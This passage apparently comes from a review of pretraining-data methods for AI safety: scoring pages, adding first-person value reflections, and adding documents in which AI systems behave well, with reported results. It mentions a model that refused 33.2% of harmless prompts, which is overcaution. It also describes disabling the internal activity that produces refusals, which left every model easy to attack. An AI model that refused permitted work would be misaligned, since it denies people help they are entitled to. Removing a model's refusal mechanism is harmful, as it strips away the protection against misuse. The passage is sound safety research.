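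Each of these actions still needs a rule for which pages to change. Maini and colleagues scored pages with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as few pages as possible. Milder actions can have side effects too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that, in its tests, this model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as the paper's own models.

#### Adding reflections

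*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds reflections to harmful documents. These are short first-person comments based on a list of values, and they average 53 tokens. It also adds them to a random sample of other documents with the same total length as the harmful ones.

The classifier's many false positives matter less here than in a filter, because a benign document with a comment added is still useful training text. The number of harmful documents it misses is unknown.

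The paper also tests filtering at the same threshold by training a model that learns nothing from documents scored 3 or more. Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining followed the list of values more closely, made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas and resisted attacks better than this filtered model. After pretraining, all the models received the same further training on text written in the style of the comments. The improvement on moral dilemmas depended on this match in style, so the comments might help less in an ordinary training pipeline.

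The threshold still creates a jump, because a document just above it always gets a comment, while one just below has roughly a 6% chance of being randomly sampled for one. But the threshold's exact position probably matters less than it would in a filter, because comments on harmless documents were useful too. In a smaller experiment, the models did worse when only harmful documents had comments.

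However, comments don't remove dangerous knowledge. When the researchers disabled the part of each model's internal activity that produces refusals, all the models became easy to attack, and those trained with comments lost the most protection. Anyone who can download a model can do the same, so a developer who wants to keep weapons knowledge out of an open model still needs a filter.

#### Adding good examples

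A pipeline can avoid scoring the existing corpus by adding text to it instead. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model behaves worse after reading about badly behaved AI. One model trained on unfiltered text, and another on text filtered with a list of patterns to remove most discussion of AI. A third trained on the unfiltered text plus generated documents, about 1% of its training data, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions.

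| Source of the test questions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Good examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 45% | 31% | 9% |
| Textbooks | 40% | 22% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than filtering. The result on the article questions may overstate the benefit, because the researchers generated about 2,800 documents on situations like the one in each question. But they generated none for the textbook questions, where the improvement was almost as large. The improvement also persisted after later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The added text lowered average scores on general benchmarks by at most four percentage points.

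Also filtering the data made little further difference. For a developer who wants to change how a model tends to behave, the filter's strictness may therefore matter less than the added text. The developer still has to decide how much text to add and what counts as good behaviour, but neither decision requires a threshold.
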